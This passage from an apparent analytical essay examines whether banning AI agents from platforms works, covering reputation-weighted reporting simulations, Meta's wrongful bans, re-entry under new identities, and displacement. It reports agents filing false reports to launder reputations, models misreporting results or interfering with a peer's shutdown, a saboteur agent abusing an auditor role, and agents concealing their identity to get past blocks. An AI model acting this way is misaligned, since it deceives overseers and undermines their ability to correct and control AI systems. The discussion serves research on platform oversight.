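An agent can hide false reports among true ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent that files 300 reports under RepVote can make 100 of them false and still have a newcomer's reputation. Under EscRepVote, it can make only nine false. Counting every false report three times, without escalation, would allow 42.

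But escalation also heavily penalizes honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose the checker rejects one in ten of an agent's reports, perhaps wrongly. Under RepVote, the agent's reputation settles at about 0.9. Under EscRepVote, it is back at 2/3 after 20 reports and down to 0.36 after 100. In the long run, any steady rate of rejections, however low, drives an agent's reputation towards zero. The simulations were probably too short for this to do much damage. A platform that ran for years would need some way to discount old mistakes, which would make laundering somewhat easier again.

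The mechanism also needs stable identities. An agent with a ruined reputation would be back at 2/3 if it could open a new account.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The researchers compared the mechanisms by the share of violators each one removed and the share of innocent agents it removed in the process. They combined these into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A mechanism that consistently removed violators at twice the rate of innocent agents would score 2.

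| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The three middle columns are for the fine-tuned bad agents. The last column also covers the agents with hostile prompts.

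Naive scored below 1 in five of the 12 settings, so removing agents at random would have worked better in those five. Even the tiny checker helped, and Checked did at least as well as Naive in every setting.

Backfire, which removes an agent if the checker rejects even one of its reports, was the best mechanism in five settings. In all five, the bad agents' prompts hinted at abusing reports or demanded it. This makes sense because agents that constantly file false reports will soon get themselves removed. But Backfire also had the worst score of any mechanism, 0.72, in the chatbot environment with fine-tuned agents. Some honest reports will always be mistaken or look mistaken to a weak checker, so a platform that uses Backfire will also remove honest agents that report misbehavior.

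EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third by 0.01 in the other. It never removes an agent for a false report, but gives that agent's reports less weight. It also used less of the checker's time than Checked did in eight settings. If a platform doesn't know what kind of bad agents it faces, EscRepVote looks like the safest choice of the five.

The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. When Ye and Steinhardt varied k in a smaller test, one setting's score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64 as k rose from 1 to 7, which they attribute to chance. A score of 1.77 or 2.39 still means that many innocent agents are excluded, which a real platform might well find unacceptable.

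The experiment also makes several simplifications. Agents are either good or bad, whereas a real agent might follow the rules for months and then break one under pressure. Removal is the only sanction, so a mechanism can't respond to weak evidence with a lighter penalty. Nobody tries to manipulate the checker, although an agent that can write persuasive advertisements might also learn to make convincing excuses.

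In these simulations, another language model, GPT-5-mini, decided what really counted as a violation by reading each agent's output afterwards, including its written reasoning. Its verdicts matched those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, for 81 to 89% of agents. Overall, GPT-5-mini missed violations more often than it reported false ones.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common misbehavior is. GPT-5-mini flagged 60 (18%) of the 339 chatbot agents that GPT-5.4 considered innocent, but 88% of its flags were still correct because well over half of the agents in that sample were violators. If a platform used it with the same error rates on a population in which 1% of agents misbehave, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. With its lower error rates on the marketing agents, the figure would be about 20%. GPT-5-mini only scored the simulations, but a platform could easily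 use a similar model to decide on bans, and high precision in a test with many offenders would be weak evidence that those bans were correct.

The effect of the base rate on reports from other agents is less clear. If few agents were bad, few would file malicious reports, so honest agents would be at less risk from them. But more of the false reports would be honest mistakes, against which EscRepVote has less of an advantage. Ye and Steinhardt kept the share of bad agents at half throughout, so their results don't show how well any of the mechanisms would do on a mostly honest platform.

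### When agents don't report

Agents can also fail to report real violations, which leaves offenders in place and lowers p. In the example with 10,000 agents, if all 198 wrong flags reach the platform but only half of the 95 correct ones do, the share of correct flags falls from about a third to about a fifth.

Agents sometimes fail to report violations because they aren't paying attention to them. In early trials of the chatbot environment, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents thought almost entirely about writing a good answer and rarely considered reporting an opponent, even when its answer clearly broke the norms. The researchers had to add a reminder to every round, telling agents to consider whether their last opponent had done anything they should report.

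The same reminder included an instruction to think about improving their leaderboard position, which may have encouraged some agents to connect reporting with winning. This can't fully explain the false reports, since the marketing agents had no leaderboard and also filed many of them.

More worryingly, agents may notice a violation and protect the offender. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task that could lead to another model's shutdown, along with information about how the two had worked together. They never asked it to protect the other model. All eight did so at least some of the time, for example by misreporting results or interfering with the shutdown. The models protected a peer more if it had been cooperative, but they also protected one they recognised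 as uncooperative. The highest rate of protection was 99%.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study with five of the models and confirmed that the behaviour exists and is usually stronger towards a peer with a good record. The size of the effect is less certain. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

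The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models tested protected the employee about as much as they protected an AI agent. So the behavior may be closer to a general reluctance to get a colleague into serious trouble than to loyalty among AIs.

These experiments are about shutdown, which is more severe than exclusion. An agent that would lie to prevent a shutdown may be willing to report another agent that would only lose access to a forum. If the reluctance does carry over, it will distort flags. The agents that know an offender best have often worked with it successfully, and they would be the least willing to report it. Rivals would readily report an agent whether or not it had done anything wrong. The number of reports against an agent would then reflect its popularity as much as its conduct.

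Agents can also miss a violation that looks legitimate. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, by the blogger computationalphilosopher, describes 11 runs in which six agents carried out a research project together. In six of the runs, one agent had secret instructions that would distort the results. In one of those, the saboteur worked on the analysis, and an auditor agent objected to an undocumented change to the data. The auditor accepted the change once the saboteur documented it. In other runs, the team noticed the problem and refused to use the saboteur's work.

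When the saboteur was the auditor, it used that position to alter everyone else's code. This result comes from a single model and few runs, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. But it suggests that misjudging an agent is particularly harmful when that agent has the power to check others.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

A wrong exclusion does much less damage if someone quickly reverses it. The most extensive recent evidence on whether that happens comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and concerns people rather than AI agents. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would play a larger part in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals.

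That same month, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. The company accused her of fraud and deception, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. She appealed. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal in an automated reply that said, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

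Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had hijacked them. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. In a case like hers, the platform might punish the wrong person even if the flag is right about what the account did. The same could happen to the operator of a hijacked AI agent.

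Meta disputes that automation is to blame. A spokesman told the Times that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair objection to using these five cases against the new system. But we can't tell from a 13% reduction how many mistakes remain. If the 198 wrong flags in the earlier example fell by 13%, 172 would remain, and most exclusions would still be wrong.

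Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. A signature doesn't prove that a ban was wrong, since people who were rightly banned also complain.

Better evidence comes from two bodies that review Meta's decisions. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear difficult cases, published its first decision about a disabled account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, in June 2026. The Board found that the ban was correct because the user had made severe threats of violence against a journalist, but it had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. The Board drew on more than 750 public comments, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

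MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that many of the people who commented had been unable to appeal or had never received an explanation. Many also thought software had made the decision without human involvement, even on appeal. They could not be sure, but the suspicion is understandable, because by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. The company was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

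An automated appeal can work well if it doesn't make the same errors as the first system. If it evaluates the same evidence in the same way, it is likely to repeat the original mistake.

It is very hard for people outside a company to check whether it has wrongly blocked an account. Users in the European Union can take a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body whose decisions don't bind the platforms. In the year to March 2026, it handled 4,600 appeals from people who said Meta had wrongly blocked their Facebook, Instagram or Threads accounts. Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2%, as The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* reports.

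Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour by default when a platform doesn't hand over the content, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many such decisions. In these cases nobody independent could look at the evidence, so the decisions don't prove that the platform was wrong. The share of Meta's bans that are wrong therefore remains unknown, and p can't be estimated from the number of bans that Meta reverses, since many wrong ones may never get a proper review.

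Prominent users do seem to get faster corrections, whereas Hanson waited a week for a refusal. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, in the middle of a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, though its administrators couldn't get in for several hours. In Brazil, where Meta was in court over its treatment of the presidential candidates, the company said its measures included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

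The No Kings case also involves AI agents in a small way. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting for the suspension. The next day, Wallace reports, a Meta vice president said instead that Meta had noticed a Claude tool going through posts and profiles in rapid bursts, and that its automatic defences had suspended the account in error. Reading many pages quickly can be a sign of an attack, but it is also how a harmless AI agent does research. A detector that learned from human users what suspicious behaviour looks like may have a much higher rate of wrong flags for agents than for people.

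In other respects, a wrongful ban probably matters less for an agent than for a person. Hanson lost a business that had taken years to build, while many operators could switch to another service the same afternoon. But a shop or a school that depends on its agent could lose as much as she did. Guilty and innocent agents alike could also file thousands of appeals with almost no effort, which would give platforms another reason to have software answer them.

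## Returning under a new identity

An operator who loses an appeal, or doesn't file one, can open a new account. If opening one is free, a ban keeps the operator out only until they sign up again. This is the second premise of the case against exclusion. Economists worked out much of the theory behind it more than twenty years ago, when the problem was people misbehaving on forums and auction sites.

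### Why free names undo punishment

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper's account of a woman who joined an online support group for eating disorders with a made-up history. The members found out and chased her away. She then joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her.

Their model reduces this to a simple game. In each round, players are paired at random and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, both get 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After every round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Players can look up any name's past actions but can't see who is using the name.

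Cooperation is easy to sustain if names are permanent. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved in the last round, and they cheat anyone who didn't. Someone who cheats gains 1, then loses 2 by accepting the punishment in the next round.

The same rule fails if players can freely change their names. A player can cheat and return under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with this apparent newcomer because the punishment applies only to the old name.

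The group could try collective punishment, in which everyone stops cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory, the threat deters cheating, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat by mistake or for fun, ending cooperation for everyone.

Distrusting newcomers does discourage participants from changing identities, because it makes a name with a good record worth keeping. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues," veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own.

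The dues have to be large enough that players don't gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. A veteran gains 1 by cheating, so starting again as a newcomer must lower their later payoff by at least 1 on average. A newcomer cheated by a veteran gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. But some cheaters will leave before they face any dues, and others will be paired with another newcomer, so veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 0.95.

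That is a fairly small loss, but it grows with turnover. If 25% of players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers 76% of the time, and the average payoff falls to 0.86. Above about 38% turnover, the required rate of cheating exceeds 100%, so even cheating newcomers every time is not enough.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, when the population is large and players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which players distrust newcomers. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can freely change names. In their examples from real markets, eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and among people who traded playing cards by post, whoever had no reputation had to send first.

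This is theory, with examples about people, but it applies to software better than most evidence about people does. It assumes only that the players respond to gains and losses, which reasonably describes many operators. The main difference is that someone may create an agent for a single task and delete it an hour later, and a population of such agents turns over far too quickly for dues to work. An operator may stay for years, so a reputation attached to the operator is much more likely to keep its agents from misbehaving.

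### What probation costs

A platform can charge dues openly by putting every new account on probation, with fewer permissions and lower earnings. In a hypothetical example, an offender gains 2 per round and the platform catches it after 10 rounds, so it leaves with 20. A new identity costs 1, and each round of probation costs 3.

| Rounds of probation | Cost of returning | Gain from returning | Does it pay to return? |
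|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 20 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 20 | Yes, barely |
| 7 | 1 + 21 = 22 | 20 | No |

Seven rounds of probation deter the offender, but every honest newcomer also loses 22. An honest agent that earns 1 per round after probation needs another 22 rounds to break even, so an agent that someone wants to run for an afternoon will never join.

The total can be very large. Suppose that one newcomer in every hundred is a returning offender. The other 99 lose 99 × 21 = 2,079 to probation alone. If probation's only benefit is keeping that one offender out, it is worthwhile only if the offender would do about a hundred times as much harm as it gains. That is conceivable for fraud or malware, but probably not for mild spam. This comparison somewhat understates the value of probation, which also discourages existing members from offending, since they would have to go through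 it again.

Faster detection allows a shorter probation for everybody. If the platform catches the offender after five rounds instead of ten, the offender gains only 10, and four rounds of probation are enough to outweigh that (1 + 12 = 13).

Exclusion can also reduce harm when the second premise is true of every offender and none is deterred from returning. With five rounds of probation, the offender returns every time, but if it has to behave during probation, it does harm in only 10 of every 15 rounds. In the earlier calculation, the share of activity that continues is then r = 0.67, and m = 1 because the harm in each active round is unchanged. With p = 0.8, h = 10 and c = 5 as before, and no deterrence, exclusion prevents 0.8 × 10 × 0.33 = 2.7 units of harm, against a loss of 1. This leaves out the burden of probation on honest newcomers. If re-entry is instant and there is no probation,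 r is 1 and exclusion prevents no harm.

A platform could charge an entry fee instead. A fee wastes less than a slow registration process, since someone else receives the money, and it could even go back to the members. But the same fee is a heavier burden on poor players than on wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor players value money a hundred times as much as wealthy players do. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating and values money so little that only a fee of at least 100 would be a deterrent. The average player stays for ten rounds, so a poor player can expect to earn about 10 in total and won't pay 100 to join. The best fee will often keep out some honest players and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

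Fines have a similar weakness. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Incentive-compatible mechanisms for norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems* that it may be impossible to collect a fine from an agent that can leave and rejoin under another identity. They designed a system in which every agent pays a small fee in tokens to use the service, and the fees reward agents for monitoring one another. In their model, this can make violations arbitrarily rare. Because the fee is collected at the time of use, the system doesn't have to pursue offenders who have left.

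### One operator with many names

An operator can also hold several identities at once. If it has twenty accounts, a ban on one leaves the other nineteen, which may have finished their probation long ago.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, it is practically impossible for members of a large network to confirm that two names belong to different parties.

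"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) argues that two parties can directly prove they are separate only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. But computing power is unequal. A party with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members, or as any number if the network doesn't test everyone simultaneously. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If three vouchers are enough, three dishonest members can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.

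A system can tolerate fewer bad parties when each can hold several identities. If it can tolerate up to 30% of its identities being bad, and each bad party can hold ten, it can tolerate only 3% of parties being bad.

Stable identities protect innocent agents as well as helping to keep banned agents out. Under both reporting mechanisms described earlier, RepVote and EscRepVote, a report from a new account is enough to trigger a check, so an operator with ten new accounts can have a rival checked ten times. If the checker wrongly convicts an innocent agent 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, an innocent rival's chance of being banned rises to about 18%.

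Douceur's solution is an authority that certifies identities. Some systems already depend on one implicitly. For example, a network that recognises its members by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns them. Later researchers did not find an easy alternative. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem and found that roughly half either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it.

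### What is different about AI agents

The operator of a banned agent can copy its skills and memory to a new account in minutes, at almost no cost. People who return after a ban have to start again, and their habits, grudges or spelling often give them away.

Probation works because offenders lose something by waiting, but software also loses less, since an idle agent has nothing better to do. Suppose that a returning offender loses 0.5 in each round of probation instead of 3. Deterring it would then take 39 rounds instead of seven. An honest newcomer may still lose as much per round as before, because its user wants something done today. A probation that consists only of waiting could therefore easily stop honest newcomers rather than offenders. It would be better to require something that is harder for offenders than for honest agents, such as a long record of dealings that other parties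 confirm, though an operator with many accounts might be able to supply the confirmations too.

It is also harder to tell whether an agent has returned. Idowu and colleagues leave open how large a change to the model makes a new agent. Recognising agents by their behaviour is also difficult in practice, because thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model and write in much the same way. A rule that treats similar conduct as evidence of a banned user's return could produce many more false positives for agents than for people.

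The operator, however, usually stays the same. An agent's name, memory and model can all change overnight, while the person paying for it keeps the same bank account and legal name. There are also far fewer operators than agents. The Moltbook figures mentioned earlier work out at roughly 88 agents per person, so a platform that counted people would have had a much smaller problem.

### Identifiers that last

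Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one for each "arena", which could be a single site or a whole family of support groups. People can still join under an ordinary name, but other participants will distrust them. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment from established participants.

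The identifier doesn't have to reveal anyone's real name. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has never had an identifier for the arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet inside. The intermediary now knows that she has a certified pseudonym, but not what it is. It could still guess the pseudonym if she used it right after her request, so she would have to wait a while.

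A weaker version of the idea has been applied to people. For a time, the Huffington Post required commenters to authenticate their accounts through Facebook, so a blocked commenter also needed a new Facebook account to return.

For AI agents, somebody first has to decide what each identifier belongs to. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly on this point.

- A company's key: in May 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, promoted a scheme called Web Bot Auth. An agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the company behind the agent has published.
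- A user's permission: *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocols behind "log in with" buttons. The agent carries a credential that links it to the person it works for and lists what that person has allowed it to do.
- A legal identity: *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses binding an agent to a person or company that others can hold responsible.
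- A registered owner: this is the idea behind Meta's registry of Moltbook agents.

Banning a company's key would cut off everyone who uses its agents, including people who did nothing wrong. Banning a user would be more precise, but the website would need to trust whoever verified that user. A platform also can't just copy the rule of one identifier per person, because many operators have good reasons to run several agents. It could instead let an operator register any number of agents under one lasting identity, so that they all share a reputation. That would suit a hobbyist with three agents better than a firm with 10,000, some of which will misbehave even if the firm is careful.

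There are also more general objections to lasting identifiers.

The most obvious problem with having one identifier follow a person's agents everywhere is the loss of privacy. Websites can combine their records and learn which illnesses the person asks about, what the person buys and whom the person contacts. Friedman and Resnick take anonymity seriously for this reason and mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and support groups for people with AIDS. Their separate identifiers for separate arenas protect privacy fairly well, but a ban in one arena then has no effect in the next. Stronger privacy therefore makes it easier for offenders to move elsewhere.

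Whoever issues identifiers also becomes a gatekeeper, able to refuse a newcomer, charge too much or favour its own products. Douceur's result makes such a gatekeeper hard to avoid, because an identity proves very little without some authority behind it. Competing issuers would reduce the danger, but they would have to share records to stop an operator from registering with each of them.

Finally, thieves can steal credentials, which could get an honest operator banned, as happened to Athenia Rodney at Meta. The more trust an identifier brings, the more it is worth stealing. If the identifier is also irreplaceable, the victim can't start again. A workable system would therefore need a way to replace stolen identifiers, and offenders would try to use it too.

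### Who is left after a sweep

Even if nobody ever came back, exclusion would leave a higher share of violators that are hard to catch. Suppose a platform has 100 violators, of which 60 are easy to catch and 40 are hard. Each easy one has a 0.9 probability of being caught in a sweep, and each hard one has a 0.2 probability. On average, one sweep removes 54 of the easy ones and eight of the hard ones. That leaves six easy and 32 hard, which raises the hard-to-catch share from 40% to 84%.

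This alone is not an argument against the sweep, which removed 62 violators and cut the number of hard-to-catch ones from 40 to 32. The danger comes from what the platform does next.

A second sweep with the same detector would remove only about 12 violators. A manager who sees bans fall from 62 to 12 might conclude that the problem is nearly solved, even though 26 violators remain, almost all of them hard to detect.

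The bans also become less accurate. Suppose the platform has 9,900 honest agents and its detector wrongly flags 2% of them in each sweep. The first sweep produces 62 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, so 24% are right. The second produces about 12 correct flags and 194 wrong ones, so only 6% are right. If the first sweep was barely worthwhile, repeating it could easily do more harm than good.

If operators can see which agents survived, they can make the problem worse by replacing the agents they lost with copies of the survivors. Suppose they bring the number of violators back to 100 by copying the survivors in proportion. About 84 are now hard to catch, and the next sweep removes 31 violators instead of 62. This is a worst case, since operators may not know which agents survived or why, and the platform can improve its detector in the meantime. But the simulated violators learned to recognise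 enforcers, which suggests that offenders don't need much information to adapt.

### The incentive to hide

A platform that bans agents for being AI, whether or not they do damage, selects against honest agents. In ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), the editor who blocked the bot Tom says Wikipedia was lucky that Tom had been open about itself, because others have an interest in hiding what they are.

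Suppose 100 AI agents use a site, and half of them disclose that they are AI agents. If the site bans those 50 and detects and removes a fifth of the rest, 40 undisclosed agents remain. The site has lost all the agents that were honest about what they are, including those that did good work, and it now has less idea of how many agents use it.

Whether an agent's operator will hide depends on what the operator would lose by disclosing. Suppose access to a site is worth 10, and an agent that discloses gets nothing. An agent that hides has a 0.8 probability of keeping its access, which is worth 8 on average, and a 0.2 probability of being caught and penalized. The penalty must exceed 40 to make hiding unprofitable. In the earlier example, an operator could get back in after a ban for only 22, so no ban could impose a penalty that large.

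Now suppose the site gives limited access, worth 5, to agents that don't hide. Hiding is then worth only 3 more than disclosure, and any penalty above 15 is enough to discourage it, so a ban with a penalty of 22 would work. Bans may therefore be more effective if the site reserves them for concealment and offers honest agents something worth having. This only helps with agents the site can tolerate, and fraudsters have reasons to hide under any policy.

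#### Perplexity's crawler

The AI search company Perplexity has been in two disputes over whether its software identifies itself. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused it of using undeclared crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to reach sites that prohibited its bots. Cloudflare had set up new websites that prohibited all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawlers.

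Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for millions of daily requests that came from an outside browser service with other customers. It also argued that an assistant that opens a page to answer a question a user has just asked is different from a crawler that collects pages in bulk. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that the forbidden pages reached Perplexity, but weaker evidence of how much of the undeclared traffic was Perplexity's. The two companies' public disagreement shows how hard it is to attribute traffic without signed requests.

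#### Perplexity's shopping agent

The other dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon told Perplexity that all agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet's agent was not permitted there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. It alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the barrier. Amazon sued in November. According to CX Dive, it accuses Perplexity of refusing to identify its agents and passing them off as an ordinary browser.

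Perplexity said that users' login details stay on their devices and that easier shopping is good for customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me, so its decisions about which agents to admit affect its competitors.

In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon an order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping bots, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. An appeals court put that order on hold a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

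The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under US and Californian anti-hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges described a browser that runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

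The judges decided that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one accessing the store. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

The ruling is narrow. The law firm WSGR warns that it doesn't protect AI companies from claims based on contract or other areas of law, and that it might not cover an agent that connects to the website from its maker's servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), points to a footnote in which the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

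On 10 September, the same court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon had started to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. It had also declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

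These cases show the incentive to conceal an agent. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants to be free to turn them away, so an agent that expects to be refused has little to gain by identifying itself. The cases can't show that the threat of exclusion caused anyone to conceal an agent, since both companies had commercial reasons to want access and neither accepts Amazon's account in full.

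The August ruling also makes the user the natural target of any lasting ban. In principle, banning users solves the problem of new identities, since established customers would be annoyed to lose their order history and perhaps a paid membership. But Amazon would then have to ban its own customers. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman raises the related worry that users could face legal claims for breaking terms that few of them will have read. So far, Muse's users have seen a popup saying that an unauthorised agent has broken the terms they agreed to.

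## Moving to places with less oversight

An operator who loses access to one site can move to another instead of finding a way back in. Displacement occurs when harmful activity stops in one place but continues somewhere else. The third premise of the case against exclusion is that bans often cause displacement, and that the new place has weaker oversight.

A platform that counts only what happens on its own pages will miss harm that moves elsewhere. Suppose it bans a group that writes 100 harmful posts a week, and the group then writes 40 a week on another site. The platform records a drop of 100 posts a week, but the total has fallen by only 60. If each of those 40 posts does three times as much damage as before, total harm has risen by 20% despite the drop in posts.

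Criminologists have worried for decades about displacement, where better locks on one street just send burglars to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder in particular situations. Crime moved in 26% of the 574 comparisons they could make, and in 27% it also fell in places that the measure didn't cover. Where crime moved to nearby areas, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. These results are encouraging, but changing websites takes a minute, whereas a burglar has to learn a new area. Bans on social media are a closer comparison, although they also involve people rather than AI agents.

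### Closing forums but keeping their users

The simplest case is deplatforming (removal from an online platform by its owner) that removes a community but not its members' accounts. Reddit, which consists of thousands of separate forums, has done this several times. In 2015 it closed a handful of forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many users of the closed forums left Reddit and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Hate speech did not increase in the forums they moved to.

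In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) object that such results mix the loss of posts in the banned forums with changes in behaviour elsewhere, because the earlier research included what people had written in those forums. Suppose someone writes ten slurs a month in a forum that Reddit then closes, and two a month elsewhere. If they keep writing two a month elsewhere, their total falls by 83% even though their behaviour there hasn't changed.

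Their own study leaves out everything written in the banned forums. On 29 June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content. The researchers identified 112 of the larger ones and found about 189,000 people who had commented in them early that year. They compared these people with other Reddit users before and after the ban, using an archive of about 2.1 billion comments.

The core users, who had spent the largest share of their time in the banned forums, stayed on Reddit and commented more on the rest of the site than before. The increase was 10% according to the paper's introduction, but about 5% according to its results section. The increase came from core users of left-wing forums, who commented about 15% more, while right-wing core users commented as much as before.

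But people who had used the banned forums wrote about 20% fewer slurs per comment elsewhere on Reddit, and the drop was about as large for core users as for occasional visitors. A core user who wrote 10% more comments elsewhere, with 20% fewer slurs in each, would write 12% fewer slurs there (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), in addition to the slurs that disappeared with the forum.

Most of the drop remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared people within the same discussion, so users moving to politer forums does not fully explain it. The old communities also did not regroup on Reddit. Former users of the banned forums replied to each other more often for about a week, apparently to talk about the ban, and then no more often than expected.

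The use of slurs took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think people had been bringing the banned forums' way of talking into other conversations, and gradually stopped once they no longer read those forums. They find fear of further bans a less convincing explanation, because Reddit had punished forums and not individuals. They also acknowledge that a list of known slurs will miss newly invented ones.

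The larger gap is that Di Lizia and Shevchenko could not track what users did outside Reddit. If people had moved their most hateful conversations to another site, Reddit's comments would look much the same. At least one forum, r/gendercritical, tried to rebuild itself on a separate website. Di Lizia and Shevchenko answer that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, had no noticeable influx after the ban, and that users with a good substitute elsewhere would hardly have spent more time on Reddit. The second argument is weaker for right-wing users, who did not spend more time there.

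### Communities that move together

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. Its moderators had prepared the new site months earlier. r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017. The researchers used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

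Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump forum and 73% for the incels, and fewer new members joined. The researchers estimate that the incel community went from about 225 newcomers a day to about ten, since people browsing Reddit could no longer come across it by chance. Posting on the Trump site later rose again, but the researchers attribute this to the protests after the killing of George Floyd, and the increase disappears when they exclude those weeks.

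Posts per user rose by 31% on the Trump site and 123% on the incel site because the casual members had stayed behind. The researchers found that members who kept the same username had already been unusually active on Reddit, and that they posted less after the move. The higher average made the people who remained seem more committed, which could easily be mistaken for radicalisation.

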